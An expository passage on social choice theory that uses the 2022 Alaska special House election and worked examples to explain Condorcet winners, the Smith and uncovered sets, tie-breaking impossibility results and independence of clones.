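Alaska held a special election for its seat in the US House of Representatives after the incumbent died. Two Republicans, Nick Begich and Sarah Palin, ran against a Democrat, Mary Peltola. These counts, which leave out write-in candidates, come from Graham-Squire and McCune (2022), in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*:

| First choice | Then Begich | Then Palin | Then Peltola | No second choice | Total |
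|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Begich** | – | 27,053 | 15,467 | 11,290 | 53,810 |
| **Palin** | 34,049 | – | 3,652 | 21,272 | 58,973 |
| **Peltola** | 47,407 | 4,645 | – | 23,747 | 75,799 |

Instant runoff eliminated Begich, and Peltola then beat Palin by 91,266 to 86,026. But Begich was the Condorcet winner, preferred to Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451 and to Palin by 101,217 to 63,618.

The two Republicans lost despite having 59.8% of the first places between them, but only 61,102 voters, or 32.4%, ranked both above Peltola, which is far from a mutual majority. Begich's claim rests on two different majorities of those who expressed a preference. Palin's supporters gave him his win over Peltola, and Peltola's gave him his win over Palin.

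The election is also a real case of the no-show paradox, because some voters helped elect their last choice, Peltola, by turning out. If 6,000 of the voters who ranked Palin first and Begich second had stayed home, Palin would have been eliminated first, and Begich would have beaten Peltola by 81,859 to 79,451.

### Ballots that stop early

Many voters in both elections ranked only one candidate. McCune and Wilson put the typical share of such voters in American three-candidate elections at about 35%. The surveys treat all unranked candidates as tied for last place, so a ballot for Palin alone counts for her against both Begich and Peltola but doesn't affect the contest between those two.

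When some voters don't rank every candidate, a candidate can win a head-to-head contest without a majority of all voters. Montroll's 4,067 votes against Kiss were 46.0% of the 8,833 ballots, and Begich's 87,859 against Peltola were 46.6% of 188,582. If a Condorcet winner needed more than half of all ballots in every contest, neither election would have had one, and Condorcet consistency would not have applied. But nobody counts abstentions against the winner of an ordinary two-candidate election, so it seems reasonable to ignore them here too.

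Instant runoff has the same difficulty. In 95 of the 182 American elections, the winner of the final round had no more than half of all ballots cast. Limits on how many candidates a voter may rank make this more common. It happened in 57 of the 72 elections where such a limit prevented voters from giving a complete ranking, and in 38 of the other 110.

Fuller ballots would have changed either head-to-head result only if voters who named one candidate had very different preferences from those who ranked more. To reverse Begich's win over Peltola, at least 14,841 of the 21,272 voters who named only Palin, or 70%, would have had to prefer Peltola. Among Palin's supporters who gave a second choice, fewer than 10% chose Peltola. In Burlington, 73% of those who named only Wright would have had to prefer Kiss to Montroll, but only a quarter of Wright's other supporters did. McCune and Wilson fill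 in incomplete ballots by assuming that these voters would split like those who ranked more candidates. On that assumption, Begich would beat Peltola by about 107,070 to 81,512, and Montroll would beat Kiss by about 5,038 to 3,795. Voters who stop after one name may differ from those who continue, or may have no further preference.

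## Cycles and ties: several candidates with an equal claim

When a cycle or a tie leaves an election without a Condorcet winner, Condorcet consistency allows any result. The usual remedy is to apply Condorcet's idea to a group of candidates instead of a single one.

### The Smith set

A group of candidates is dominant if every member beats every candidate outside it. The Smith set, named after the mathematician John H. Smith, is the smallest dominant group. There is always at least one dominant group, because the group of all candidates has nobody outside it. Of any two dominant groups, one must contain the other. Otherwise the first would have a member d missing from the second, the second would have a member e missing from the first, and d and e would each have to beat the other, which is impossible. The dominant groups are therefore nested, and the Smith set is the innermost one.

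To find it, we start with the candidate who has the most head-to-head wins, counting a tie as half a win. We then add every candidate that some current member doesn't beat, and repeat until there is nobody left to add.

A Condorcet winner is always the only member of the Smith set. In the 100-voter election where a and b tie at 50 to 50, the Smith set contains a and b but not c and d. In the 15-voter profile, maximin elects a, but the Smith set is b, c and d, each of whom beats a.

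A rule that always elects a member of the Smith set is Condorcet-consistent. It also never elects a Condorcet loser, because the other candidates form a dominant group, and every dominant group contains the Smith set. It meets the mutual majority criterion because a group that a majority ranks above everyone else is also dominant.

But the requirement doesn't restrict which member of the Smith set wins. A rule that elects the oldest member satisfies it, and so does a rule that discards everyone outside the set and then uses plurality, Borda or a coin toss. In the standard three-voter cycle, all three candidates are in the set, so a rule that meets the requirement may elect any of them.

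The Smith set can also be too large, because it can include a candidate whom every voter ranks below another. Suppose three voters rank the candidates a, b, c, d; b, c, d, a; and d, a, b, c. All three prefer b to c. But c beats d, d beats a, and a beats b, so the four candidates form a cycle. No smaller group is dominant, and the Smith set therefore includes c.

### Narrowing the set by who beats whom

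Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein, in *Tournament Solutions*, survey rules that look only at who beats whom and ignore the size of the wins. One of their examples has five candidates, and three voters are enough to produce it:

| Voter | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d, e |
| 2 | c, d, a, e, b |
| 3 | e, b, d, a, c |

| Candidate | Beats | Loses to |
|---|---|---|
| a | b, c, e | d |
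| b | c, d | a, e |
| c | d, e | a, b |
| d | a, e | b, c |
| e | b | a, c, d |

The Smith set contains all five candidates, but the case for e looks weak because e beats only b, and a beats both e and b. We say that x covers y if x beats y and also beats everyone y beats, so a covers e. The uncovered set consists of the candidates nobody covers, here a, b, c and d.

If an uncovered candidate x loses to y, then x beats someone who beats y. Candidate b, for instance, loses to a and e but beats d, who beats both of them. The uncovered set also avoids the defect of the Smith set described above. If every voter ranks x above y, then x beats y, and anyone who loses to y also loses to x, so x covers y and y is excluded.

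The Banks set is built from groups of candidates whose results contain no cycle. If adding anyone else to such a group would create a cycle, the candidate who beats all the others in it is a member of the Banks set. In the example, c beats d and e, and d beats e. Adding a or b to these three would create a cycle, so c is a member. In the same way, a is a member because of the group a, b, c; b because of b, c, d; and d because of d, a, e. Candidate e is not a member because it beats only b, and a beats both of them, so a can be added to any group that e heads without creating a cycle.

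Here the Banks set and the uncovered set are the same, but in general the Banks set lies inside the uncovered set and can be smaller. Some committees vote on two options at a time, with the winner of each vote meeting the next option. If the members look ahead and vote strategically, the options that can win under some order of voting are exactly those in the Banks set. In a three-candidate cycle, the Banks set contains all three candidates, so whoever sets the order can choose the winner.

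The minimal covering set is the smallest group such that, whenever we add one outsider, some member covers that outsider within the enlarged group. Bhaskar Dutta proved in 1988 that there is always exactly one such smallest group. In the example it is a, b and d. If we add e, a covers it as before. If we add c, b covers it, because b beats both c and d, and d is the only one of the three that c beats. Among all five candidates, b failed to cover c only because c beats e and b doesn't. It seems reasonable that a win over such a weak candidate shouldn't save c.

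The three remaining candidates form a cycle, in which a beats b, b beats d, and d beats a. Copeland's rule does pick one of them, a, because it has three wins. But one of those wins is over e, the candidate the other methods ignore.

### Large random tournaments

With many candidates, these sets can fail to exclude anyone. Suppose an independent coin toss decides each contest. For y to cover x, y must beat x, which has probability 1/2, and there must be no third candidate who loses to x and beats y. Any given third candidate does this with probability 1/4. With m candidates, the expected number of pairs in which one covers the other is therefore

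m(m − 1)/2 × (3/4)^(m − 2).

This is about 1.1 for 20 candidates and 0.001 for 50, so with 50 candidates the uncovered set almost always contains every candidate. Mark Fey proved, in one paper alone and another with Alex Scott, that the Banks set and the minimal covering set also contain every candidate in nearly all large tournaments of this kind.

The Smith set and the uncovered set still tend to include everyone when the contests aren't coin tosses. Saile and Suksompong (2018), in *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments*, proved this for probabilities that differ from one contest to another, unless some results are nearly certain. They also simulated 10,000 tournaments of each size. When the stronger candidate won each contest with probability 70%, the uncovered set almost never excluded anyone once there were 100 candidates. In another version, the strongest candidate was certain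 to beat the weakest, but candidates close in strength were almost evenly matched. All the sets they tested again included everyone once there were enough candidates.

Copeland's rule and the bipartisan set are both more selective. Copeland's rule rarely returns all the candidates. The bipartisan set is defined by a lottery over the candidates. When no pairwise contest is tied, there is exactly one lottery such that no other lottery is more likely to beat it than to lose to it, and the bipartisan set contains every candidate with a positive chance in that lottery. In the five-candidate example, a, b and d each have a one-third chance. In a random tournament with an odd number of candidates, the set contains half of them on average.

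These results have little bearing on elections. The same voters decide all the contests, so the outcomes aren't independent, and few elections have 50 candidates. Brandt and Seedig (2016), in *On the Discriminative Power of Tournament Solutions*, studied eleven of these methods using real data and more realistic models of preferences, and found that most of them exclude far more candidates than one would expect from the theory.

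### What the margins add with three candidates

In a three-candidate cycle, a method that uses only who beats whom and treats all candidates alike cannot exclude anyone. If we rename a as b, b as c and c as a, the list of who beats whom stays the same. *Margin of Victory in Tournaments* (2020) requires a method to choose either both or neither of two candidates who are interchangeable in this way. To choose one of the three, a rule has to use more information, such as the margins.

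Brandt and colleagues list what various Condorcet-consistent rules return in three-candidate elections for every order of the margins. The table below shows the results for cycles without ties, with a small profile for each. The first column gives the numbers of voters with the rankings abc, bca, and cab, in that order. The second gives the margins of a over b, b over c, and c over a.

| Voters | Margins | Smith, uncovered and Banks sets, Copeland | Defensible set | Maximin | Nanson, leximin |
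|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | a, b, c | a, b, c | a, b, c | a, b, c |
| 2, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 1 | a, b, c | a, c | a, c | a |
| 3, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 1 | a, b, c | a, c | a | a |
| 4, 2, 3 | 5, 3, 1 | a, b, c | a, c | a | a |
| 4, 3, 2 | 3, 5, 1 | a, b, c | a | a | a |

The maximin column also covers Kemeny, Dodgson, Young, ranked pairs and Schulze. Leximin is maximin with a tie-break. If two candidates have the same worst margin, it compares their second-worst margins.

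A candidate x is in the defensible set if every candidate who beats x loses to some other candidate by at least as large a margin. In the fourth row, c loses to b by 3, but b loses to a by 5, so c is defensible. Joaquín Pérez showed that a Condorcet-consistent rule must choose from this set if adding a voter who ranks the winner first can never make that winner lose.

In the first row, no rule that treats all voters alike and all candidates alike can choose between the candidates. If all three margins are different, as in the last two rows, maximin returns a single winner. Equal margins are unlikely in a large election with a cycle, so the choice of rule mostly depends on whether we think the smallest majority should be overruled. Black's rule isn't in the table because it adds margins together, so their order alone doesn't determine its result.

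### Candidates who never lose

Ties raise a similar problem. A weak Condorcet winner wins or ties every head-to-head contest, and a weak Condorcet loser loses or ties every one. It may seem natural to require a rule to elect a weak winner if there is one, and never to elect a weak loser.

*Intermediate Condorcet Winners and Losers* (Barberà and Bossert, 2023) shows that no rule can always elect weak winners and exclude weak losers. Suppose there are two candidates, x and y, and two voters, one preferring each. The candidates tie, so each is both a weak winner and a weak loser. The same thing happens with any number of candidates if half the voters share one ranking and the other half hold its reverse.

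It can also happen to one candidate alone:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 2 | x, y, z, w |
| 1 | x, z, w, y |
| 1 | z, w, y, x |
| 2 | w, y, z, x |

Three voters rank x first and the other three rank x last, so x ties every contest. The other candidates form a cycle, in which y beats z, z beats w and w beats y, each by 4 to 2. So x is the only weak winner and also the only weak loser. Maximin elects x because x gets three votes in its worst contest, while each of the others gets two in theirs. Borda gives all four candidates nine points. It is unclear whether x deserves to win, and the two definitions don't settle the question because x meets both.

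Barberà and Bossert therefore propose a stricter condition. An intermediate Condorcet winner loses no contest and wins at least one, while an intermediate Condorcet loser wins none and loses at least one, so no candidate can be both. In the eight-voter example, where Black's rule elects a although c beats a and ties with b, the condition would select c, the only intermediate winner.

An intermediate winner exists unless every contest is a tie or there is a cycle. To see why, suppose some contest isn't a tie, and take its winner. If this candidate loses to nobody, they are an intermediate winner. Otherwise we move to someone who beats them and ask the same question. Each candidate we reach has at least one win, so we either stop at an intermediate winner or eventually return to an earlier candidate, which means there is a cycle. With single-peaked preferences there are no cycles, so an intermediate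 winner can be missing only if all the candidates tie with one another.

There may be several intermediate winners, however, and adding a candidate whom every voter ranks last can create a new one. Suppose one voter ranks x, z, y and the other y, x, z. Then x beats z and ties with y, while y ties both its contests, so only x qualifies. If w is added at the bottom of both ballots, y beats w and qualifies too. Barberà and Bossert also consider choosing only the intermediate winners with the most wins, which excludes y because x now has two wins and y has one. But then a candidate can lose this status because another candidate gains a win, without doing any worse in their own contests. Barberà and Bossert don't settle on either version.

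Neither version always leaves just one candidate. Suppose two voters rank x, y, z, one ranks z, y, x, and one ranks y, x, z. Then x and y tie 2 to 2, and each beats z 3 to 1. Both x and y also have a Borda total of five points. However, x has two first places and one last place, while y has one first place and is never last.

### Why a fair rule can't always name one winner

Sometimes the votes give no basis for choosing between candidates. Suppose a rule always returns a single winner and treats voters alike (anonymity) and candidates alike (neutrality). There are two voters, one ranking a above b and the other b above a. Suppose the rule elects a. If we swap the two names on both ballots, neutrality requires b to win. But the swap only exchanges the two voters' ballots, so anonymity requires a to win again. The same contradiction arises if the rule elects b. *Most Equitable Voting Rules*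 (2022) describes this incompatibility as one of the best-known results in voting theory.

Hervé Moulin showed that, with n voters and m candidates, a rule with all three properties exists if and only if m cannot be written as a sum of divisors of n greater than 1, with repeats allowed. *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020) gives a proof based on symmetries.

Take six voters and five candidates. Since 5 = 2 + 3, and both 2 and 3 divide 6, no such rule should exist. Split the candidates into two groups, {a, b} and {c, d, e}. Start with any ranking. To get the next one, swap a with b, and replace c with d, d with e and e with c. After six steps we are back at the first ranking, so we have six ballots. Renaming the candidates this way on every ballot only changes which voter holds which ballot. But it replaces every candidate with another, so whoever wins, someone else would have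 to win too. The same construction works for any other sum of divisors.

To prove the converse, we look at all the renamings of the candidates that leave a given collection of ballots unchanged. Every renaming except the one that moves nobody changes every strict ranking, so the ballots split into batches of equal size, with one ballot for each renaming. The number of renamings therefore divides n. Candidates that these renamings can turn into one another form a group, and by a standard result about symmetries, the size of each group divides the number of renamings and hence n. If m isn't a sum of divisors of n greater than 1, at least one group has a single member, and the rule can elect that candidate without treating anyone unequally.

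With two candidates, a fair single-winner rule therefore exists only for an odd number of voters. With three, it exists unless the number of voters is a multiple of 3. A fair rule is thus possible for three candidates and two voters, but it must sometimes elect a candidate both voters rank last. If the rankings are a, b, c and b, a, c, the rule must treat a and b alike, so it has to elect c.

If we also require that a rule never elect a candidate whom everyone ranks below another, the condition becomes much stricter: no prime number up to m may divide n. If such a prime p divides n, we can split the voters into p equal groups, each ranking the same p candidates on top in a different rotation and the others below them in a fixed order. The rule can't elect any of the top p candidates, because they are interchangeable, and it can't elect any of the others, because every voter ranks them below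 the top p. With 100 voters, no fair rule of this kind exists for two or more candidates. With 101 voters, one exists for up to 100 candidates.

*An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* (2026) attributes the stricter condition to Moulin, but the two conditions differ when there are two voters and three candidates. *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences* (2015) notes that the stricter condition fails for most combinations of voters and candidates, and studies rules that treat people alike only within certain subgroups. For example, a committee that gives its chair a casting vote still treats all the other members alike.

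### Breaking the tie

A committee that needs one winner must therefore sometimes use chance or favour somebody. The main methods can give different results, as we can see by adding a voter to a balanced cycle:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 2 | a, b, c |
| 2 | b, c, a |
| 2 | c, a, b |
| 1 | a, c, b |

Without the last voter, all three candidates tie under maximin. With all seven voters, a beats b by 5 to 2, b beats c by 4 to 3, and c beats a by 4 to 3. In their worst pairwise contests, a and c each get three votes and b gets two, so a and c tie.

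Drawing lots gives each of them a 50% chance. This treats voters and candidates alike before the draw, and avoids the impossibility because the ballots no longer determine the winner. It may also discourage misreporting. Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein report that if a rule returns the whole Smith set, voters who know nothing about the tie-break can never be sure of gaining by misreporting their rankings. The same holds for the uncovered set and the minimal covering set. The disadvantage of drawing lots is that any remaining difference between the candidates has no effect on who wins.

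Breaking the tie by a fixed order, such as the alphabet, elects a. This method is predictable and easy to check, and with three candidates it prevents the no-show paradox under maximin. But it favours the same people in every election. Drawing the order by lot before each vote would remove that bias.

A chosen voter's ranking can also serve as the order, and some versions of ranked pairs use such a ranking to decide between equally large wins. This treats candidates alike but gives one voter extra power. Here a wins if the chosen voter is one of the three who prefer a to c, and c wins otherwise. If we choose the voter at random, c wins with probability 4/7, rather than the 1/2 of a coin toss.

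The extra power can hurt the voter who has it. In the three-voter cycle, suppose ties go to whichever candidate voter 1 ranks highest, so that a wins. Voter 2, whose ranking is b, c, a, can get a better result by putting c first. Then c wins with two of the three first places, although c is voter 1's last choice.

A second criterion uses information already on the ballots. In the seven-voter profile, a has eight Borda points and c has seven, so Borda elects a. Comparing second-worst results also elects a, with five votes against four. Brandt and colleagues point out that these two criteria always agree when there are three candidates. If two candidates have the same worst margin, the one with the better second margin also has the larger sum, which determines the Borda total.

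With four candidates, second-worst margins and Borda totals can favor different candidates. Suppose x has margins of −1, 1 and 7 against its rivals, while y has −1, 3 and 3. Their worst margins are equal, and y has the better second-worst margin, but x has the higher Borda total. A very large win can make up for a narrow one in the Borda total, but not when second-worst margins are compared.

A runoff is another natural way to decide between two tied candidates, but it can bring back a form of the no-show paradox, even with three candidates. In the seven-voter profile, the runoff elects c, who beats a by 4 to 3. Before the seventh voter arrived, a was tied for first place with the other two. The seventh voter ranks a first, and as a result a loses outright to c. Baldwin's rule has the same problem here, since it removes b and then compares a with c.

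The second criterion can also favour a candidate who ought to be excluded. Pierre Daunou, a French politician and scholar, wrote about elections in 1803. As Barberà and Bossert describe his method, it elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise removes Condorcet losers one after another before choosing by plurality. Suppose three voters rank the candidates x, y, z, w, v; y, z, x, w, v; and w, z, x, y, v. Candidate w ties with x and y for the most first places, but beats only v. Daunou's method removes v first, and then removes w, who loses to everyone who remains.

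Ties can also arise in the middle of a count. Ranked pairs has to process equally large wins in some order, and the order can affect the winner. One way to treat candidates alike is to consider every possible order and return everyone who wins under at least one of them. This is NP-hard for ranked pairs. *Conquering the Multiverse* (Malanowski, 2024) shows that it can be done efficiently for River, a similar rule that also skips a win over any candidate who already has an accepted loss. The result may still include several candidates, and if they are interchangeable, only a random draw or a rule that treats them unequally can choose between them.

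## Clones: which of several similar candidates should win

Candidates can also have a similar claim to win because voters see them as alike. A group of candidates are clones if no voter ranks an outsider between them. Voters may disagree about the order within the group and about how high to rank it. In a mutual majority, by contrast, voters outside the majority may rank other candidates between the group's members.

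The economist Nicolaus Tideman introduced the idea in 1987 with a story from his schooldays, which *Cloning in Elections* (Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, 2014) retells. At 12, he ran for class treasurer against Michelle and also nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. If Charlotte's voters had all backed Michelle, he would have lost 23 to 13.

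### When a similar candidate changes the result

Under plurality, clones take votes from each other. Something like this may have happened in Oregon in 1934, when Peter Zimmerman lost the Republican primary for governor and then ran as an independent. The Democrat won with 116,677 votes, against 95,519 for Zimmerman and 86,923 for the Republican nominee (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025, *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*). The two Republicans had 61% of these votes between them, but the ballots don't show how many of each one's voters would have accepted the other.

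Under Borda, adding a clone can help the original candidate win. Suppose 62 voters prefer a to b and 38 prefer b to a, so a wins. Then b's party adds b2, whom every voter ranks directly below b. With 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second, a gets 124 points, b gets 138 and b2 gets 38, so b wins although 62% of the voters rank a first.

Maximin is also vulnerable to clones. In the 15-voter profile where it elects a, every voter ranks a either first or last, so b, c and d are clones. If just one of them had run, that candidate would have beaten a by 9 to 6.

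Tideman's axiom, independence of clones, rules out all these effects. Suppose we remove one member of a clone set and at least one other member remains. The axiom requires two things:

- Some member of the set wins after the removal if and only if some member won before it.
- Each outsider wins after the removal if and only if that outsider won before it.

Instant runoff satisfies the axiom. We can see why by comparing the full election with one in which a single stand-in replaces all the clones. As long as the same outsiders and at least one clone remain, each outsider has the same number of votes in both elections, and the clones together have as many votes as the stand-in. If an outsider comes last in the full election, it has fewer votes than any clone and therefore fewer than the stand-in, so both elections remove it. If the stand-in comes last, each clone has fewer votes than any outsider,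 so the full election removes the clones one after another. Leaving ties aside, the clone set therefore survives exactly as long as its stand-in, however many members it has.

### An election with 12 voters

Neither condition says which clone should win. Berker and colleagues use this profile, in which a1 and a2 are clones:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | a1, a2, b, c |
| 2 | a2, a1, b, c |
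| 4 | b, c, a2, a1 |
| 3 | c, a2, a1, b |

Plurality elects b with four first places, but if a2 withdrew, a1 would have five and win. Instant runoff avoids this problem by removing a2 first, which gives a1 five votes. It then removes c, whose three votes also pass to a1, so a1 beats b by 8 to 4. If a1 had withdrawn instead, a2 would have won by the same count.

One of the two clones wins in every case, as independence of clones requires. Nine of the 12 voters prefer a2 to a1, but instant runoff eliminates a2 because it has the fewest first places. At that point, seven of those nine voters' ballots still count for b or c.

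Condorcet consistency doesn't help here because there is no Condorcet winner. Both clones beat b by 8 to 4, b beats c by 9 to 3, and c beats both clones by 7 to 5. If the clones had also beaten c, a2 would have been the Condorcet winner.

Whether a1's victory is a mistake depends on who should choose between the clones. The five voters who put the pair on top prefer a1 by 3 to 2, while the seven who would rather have b or c all prefer a2 to a1. Instant runoff elects a1, the clone that most of the pair's own supporters prefer.

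### Running the rule twice

In 1996, Gilbert Laffond, Jean Lainé and Jean-François Laslier proposed a stricter axiom, composition consistency, apparently without knowing of Tideman's. To check it, we divide the candidates into clone sets, some of which may have only one member. We run the rule first with each set counted as one candidate, then again among the members of each winning set, using everyone's ballots. The axiom requires this two-stage result to match the result of running the rule once on all the candidates, however we divide them into clone sets.

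In the first stage of the 12-voter election, five voters rank the pair first, then b, then c; four rank b, then c, then the pair; and three rank c, then the pair, then b. Instant runoff removes c and elects the pair by 8 to 4. In the second stage, a2 beats a1 by 9 to 3. The two stages therefore elect a2, but a single run with all four candidates elects a1, so instant runoff isn't composition-consistent.

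Composition consistency implies independence of clones. Under a composition-consistent rule, a member of a clone set wins the election exactly when the set wins a first stage that treats it as one candidate, and an outsider wins exactly when that outsider wins the first stage. If we remove one clone and another remains, the first stage changes only in the set's name, so a rule that treats candidates alike gives the same first-stage result. The removal therefore can't change whether a member of the set wins or whether a given outsider wins.

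Under composition consistency, which is stricter than independence of clones, all voters decide between the clones, including those who ranked the whole set last. Someone who thinks a group's supporters should pick its winner therefore has reason to reject composition consistency, even while accepting independence of clones.

### Which rules pass

Most of the well-known rules that satisfy independence of clones fail the stricter axiom:

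| Rule | Independence of clones | Composition consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, Borda, maximin | No | No |
| Instant runoff | Yes | No |
| Schulze | Yes | No |
| Split Cycle | Yes | No |
| Smith set | Yes | No |
| Ranked pairs, trying every order of equal wins | No | No |
| Ranked pairs, one voter breaks ties | Yes | Yes |
| Ranked pairs, each voter breaks ties in turn | Yes | No |
| Uncovered set, Gillies's version | Yes | Yes |
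| Uncovered set, Fishburn's version | No | No |

Split Cycle looks at every cycle of wins and discards the smallest win in each. It elects everyone who then has no losses left. It fails composition consistency in the same election as the Schulze rule, which has 15 voters:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 6 | a1, a2, b, c |
| 5 | c, a2, a1, b |
| 2 | b, c, a1, a2 |
| 2 | b, c, a2, a1 |

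Each clone beats b by a margin of 7, b beats c by 5, and c beats each clone by 3. Between the clones, a1 beats a2 by 8 votes to 7, a margin of 1. Under the Schulze rule, each clone has a chain of wins through b and c to the other, with strength 3. Both chains are stronger than a1's direct win, so the clones tie. Split Cycle also returns both clones, because a1's win over a2 is the smallest in a cycle of all four candidates. Both results violate composition consistency, which requires a1 to win alone.

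This failure is milder than that of instant runoff. With two clones, every chain through outsiders is matched by an equally strong chain in the opposite direction, so at worst the Schulze rule ignores the contest between the clones and returns both. It never picks the loser of that contest over the winner. In the 12-voter election it elects a2, as ranked pairs and maximin do. Schulze also describes a version with a built-in tie-break and lists composition consistency among its properties.

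The version of ranked pairs that tries every order of equal wins isn't independent of clones, because an order can treat two clones differently. Suppose b beats c by a large margin, and the clones a1 and a2 both beat b and lose to c by the same smaller margin. The method considers b's win over c first. If a1's win over b comes next, followed by c's win over a2, the final ranking can be a1, b, c, a2, with b and c between the clones.

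Tideman and his student Thomas Zavist solved this in 1989 by using one voter's ballot to order equal wins. The rule first takes the contest that involves the candidate this voter ranks highest. If two contests share that candidate, the voter's ranking of the other two candidates decides. If the voter ranks a, b, c, the order is a against b, then a against c, then b against c. A tied contest goes to whichever candidate the voter prefers. Since that voter also ranks clones next to one another, outsiders can no longer come between them in the final ranking. Berker and colleagues prove that this version is composition-consistent as well, and it is fast to compute.

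To avoid giving that voter extra power, we could let each voter break the ties in turn and return everyone who wins at least once. This treats voters alike and keeps independence of clones, but it loses composition consistency. With two voters who rank the candidates a, b, c and c, b, a, all contests are tied, so each voter's favourite wins when that voter breaks the ties, and the rule returns a and c. But a and b are clones that tie as a pair with c and tie with each other, so composition consistency requires all three candidates to win. Leaving out b hardly seems a defect of the rule, since b is nobody's favourite.

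The same two-voter example shows that no rule that returns complete rankings can be composition-consistent while treating all voters equally and all candidates equally. If we treat a and b as clones, the rule has to include the ranking b, a, c among its results. But b and c are also clones, so composition consistency requires them to be adjacent, and this ranking puts a between them.

How the uncovered set treats clones depends on how we define covering when some contests are tied. In Donald Gillies's version, x covers y, and so excludes it, if x beats y and everyone who beats x also beats y. This version is composition-consistent, while Peter Fishburn's isn't even independent of clones. In the 12-voter election, Gillies's version returns a2, b and c. It correctly excludes a1 but doesn't decide between the pair and the outsiders. The Smith set returns all four candidates. Gillies's version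 never returns a single winner unless there is a Condorcet winner, so a committee would still need another rule to choose one.

*The River Method* (Döring, Brill and Heitzig, 2025) shows that River, a close relative of ranked pairs, is independent of clones. It also shows that if every voter ranks one candidate below the same other candidate, removing the lower-ranked one doesn't change River's winner, even if the two aren't clones. Ranked pairs, Schulze and Split Cycle don't have this second property.

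### Clones and reinforcement

Independence of clones conflicts with reinforcement, the requirement that a candidate who wins in two separate electorates also wins when they vote together. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, Brandl and Brandt (2026) prove that no rule satisfies both unless it uses chance. They assume only a slightly weaker form of reinforcement and mild conditions that exclude, for example, a rule that always declares everyone tied.

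A rule that picks the winner by lottery can have both properties, along with composition consistency and Condorcet consistency. The rule that does this, called maximal lotteries, sets the probabilities so that a candidate drawn from the lottery does at least as well as any given rival on average. If there is a Condorcet winner, it wins with certainty. In the 12-voter election, the rule gives a2 a chance of 1/2, c a chance of 1/3 and b a chance of 1/6. Since a2 beats b by 4 votes and c loses to b by 6, the lottery's average margin against b is 4 × 1/2 − 6 × 1/3 = 0. The average margin is also zero against c and a2, but it is 3 against a1, so a1 has no chance of winning.

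Brandl and Brandt show that, under their conditions, maximal lotteries is the only rule that satisfies both composition consistency and the weaker form of reinforcement. This is a strong theoretical argument for the rule, but using it means accepting a one-in-six chance that b wins, even though b loses to both clones by two to one.

Scoring rules satisfy reinforcement, so they can't be independent of clones, but they differ in which clones affect them. *Characterizing the Plurality Rule via Clone Invariance* (Goto, August 2026) considers a clone that every voter ranks directly below the original. Such a clone takes no first places, so it can't change the result under plurality. Goto proves that plurality is the only rule with this immunity that also satisfies reinforcement and treats all voters equally and all candidates equally. Borda lacks this immunity, as we saw with b2 in the election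 with 62 and 38 voters.

Plurality's immunity is surprising, but it covers only the easy case. Votes split when some people prefer the newcomer, as some of Tideman's classmates preferred Charlotte to Michelle. Goto also considers clones who rank above the original on a fixed share of the ballots of each type, more than none but less than all. For these clones, with four or more candidates, the only scoring rule that always protects the original candidates' results is the one that gives every place the same points.

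### A tree of clone sets

Berker and colleagues describe a way to make any rule composition-consistent, provided it treats candidates alike. It works through nested clone sets from the largest to the smallest:

1. Arrange the clone sets in a tree. The whole field of candidates is at the root, smaller clone sets branch off from it, and single candidates are at the ends.
2. Start at the root, count each branch as one candidate, and run the rule on the branches.
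3. Move to the winning branch, or to each of them if there is a tie, and repeat until only single candidates remain.

Clone sets can overlap, which requires an extra instruction. Suppose one voter ranks a, b, c, d and the other d, c, a, b. Then c and d are clones, but so are a, b and c. If we merge a and b into one branch, leaving c and d as the other two, the second voter ranks the three branches in the reverse of the first voter's order, so any neighbouring branches form a clone set.

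At such a point, every comparison between branches divides the voters the same way, so the algorithm runs the rule only on the first two branches. If the first wins, the algorithm follows the first branch. If the second wins, it skips to the last branch, which would beat all the others for the same reason. If they tie, it follows every branch.

In the 12-voter election, the root has three branches, which are the pair, b, and c. Instant runoff chooses the pair, then chooses a2 from it by 9 to 3. The method also repairs rules that aren't independent of clones. In the Borda example, the branches are a and the set of b and b2, and a wins by 62 to 38.

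When the only clone sets are single candidates and the whole field, the new version gives the same result as the original rule. It also treats voters equally and always returns a single winner, provided the original does. If the original is Condorcet-consistent, the new version is too, because all members of a clone set have the same results against outsiders. The branch containing a Condorcet winner therefore beats every other branch, and the algorithm follows it at every step.

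The new version can lose monotonicity, the property that moving a winner up on a ballot never makes that candidate lose. Berker and colleagues show this with plurality and 11 voters:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 2 | a1, a2, a3, b |
| 4 | a3, a1, a2, b |
| 2 | a2, a3, a1, b |
| 3 | b, a1, a2, a3 |

The three clones beat b by 8 to 3. Among the clones, a1 wins with five first places, including those from b's supporters, while a3 gets four and a2 gets two. Now one of b's supporters moves a1 to the top and votes a1, b, a2, a3. This puts b between the clones, so they are no longer a clone set and the algorithm uses ordinary plurality. Candidate a3 then wins with four first places to a1's three, so a1 loses because a voter ranked it higher.

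Participation can fail in the same way. If a twelfth voter with the ranking a1, b, a2, a3 joins the original 11, the winner changes from a1 to a3, the newcomer's last choice. Ordinary plurality satisfies both properties, so the algorithm causes the failures.

Berker and colleagues prove that the new version keeps weaker forms of both properties, which apply only when a change leaves the clone sets intact. They argue that clone sets reflect real similarities between candidates, so realistic changes shouldn't break them. But here a single voter can break a clone set with an ordinary ballot.

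### Whether a clone should run

Clones also matter to candidates deciding whether to stand. Berker and colleagues measure how close two candidates are by the size of the smallest clone set that contains both. They assume that each candidate most prefers to win and otherwise wants the winner to be as close to them as possible. In the 12-voter election, a1 would therefore rather lose to a2 than to b or c.

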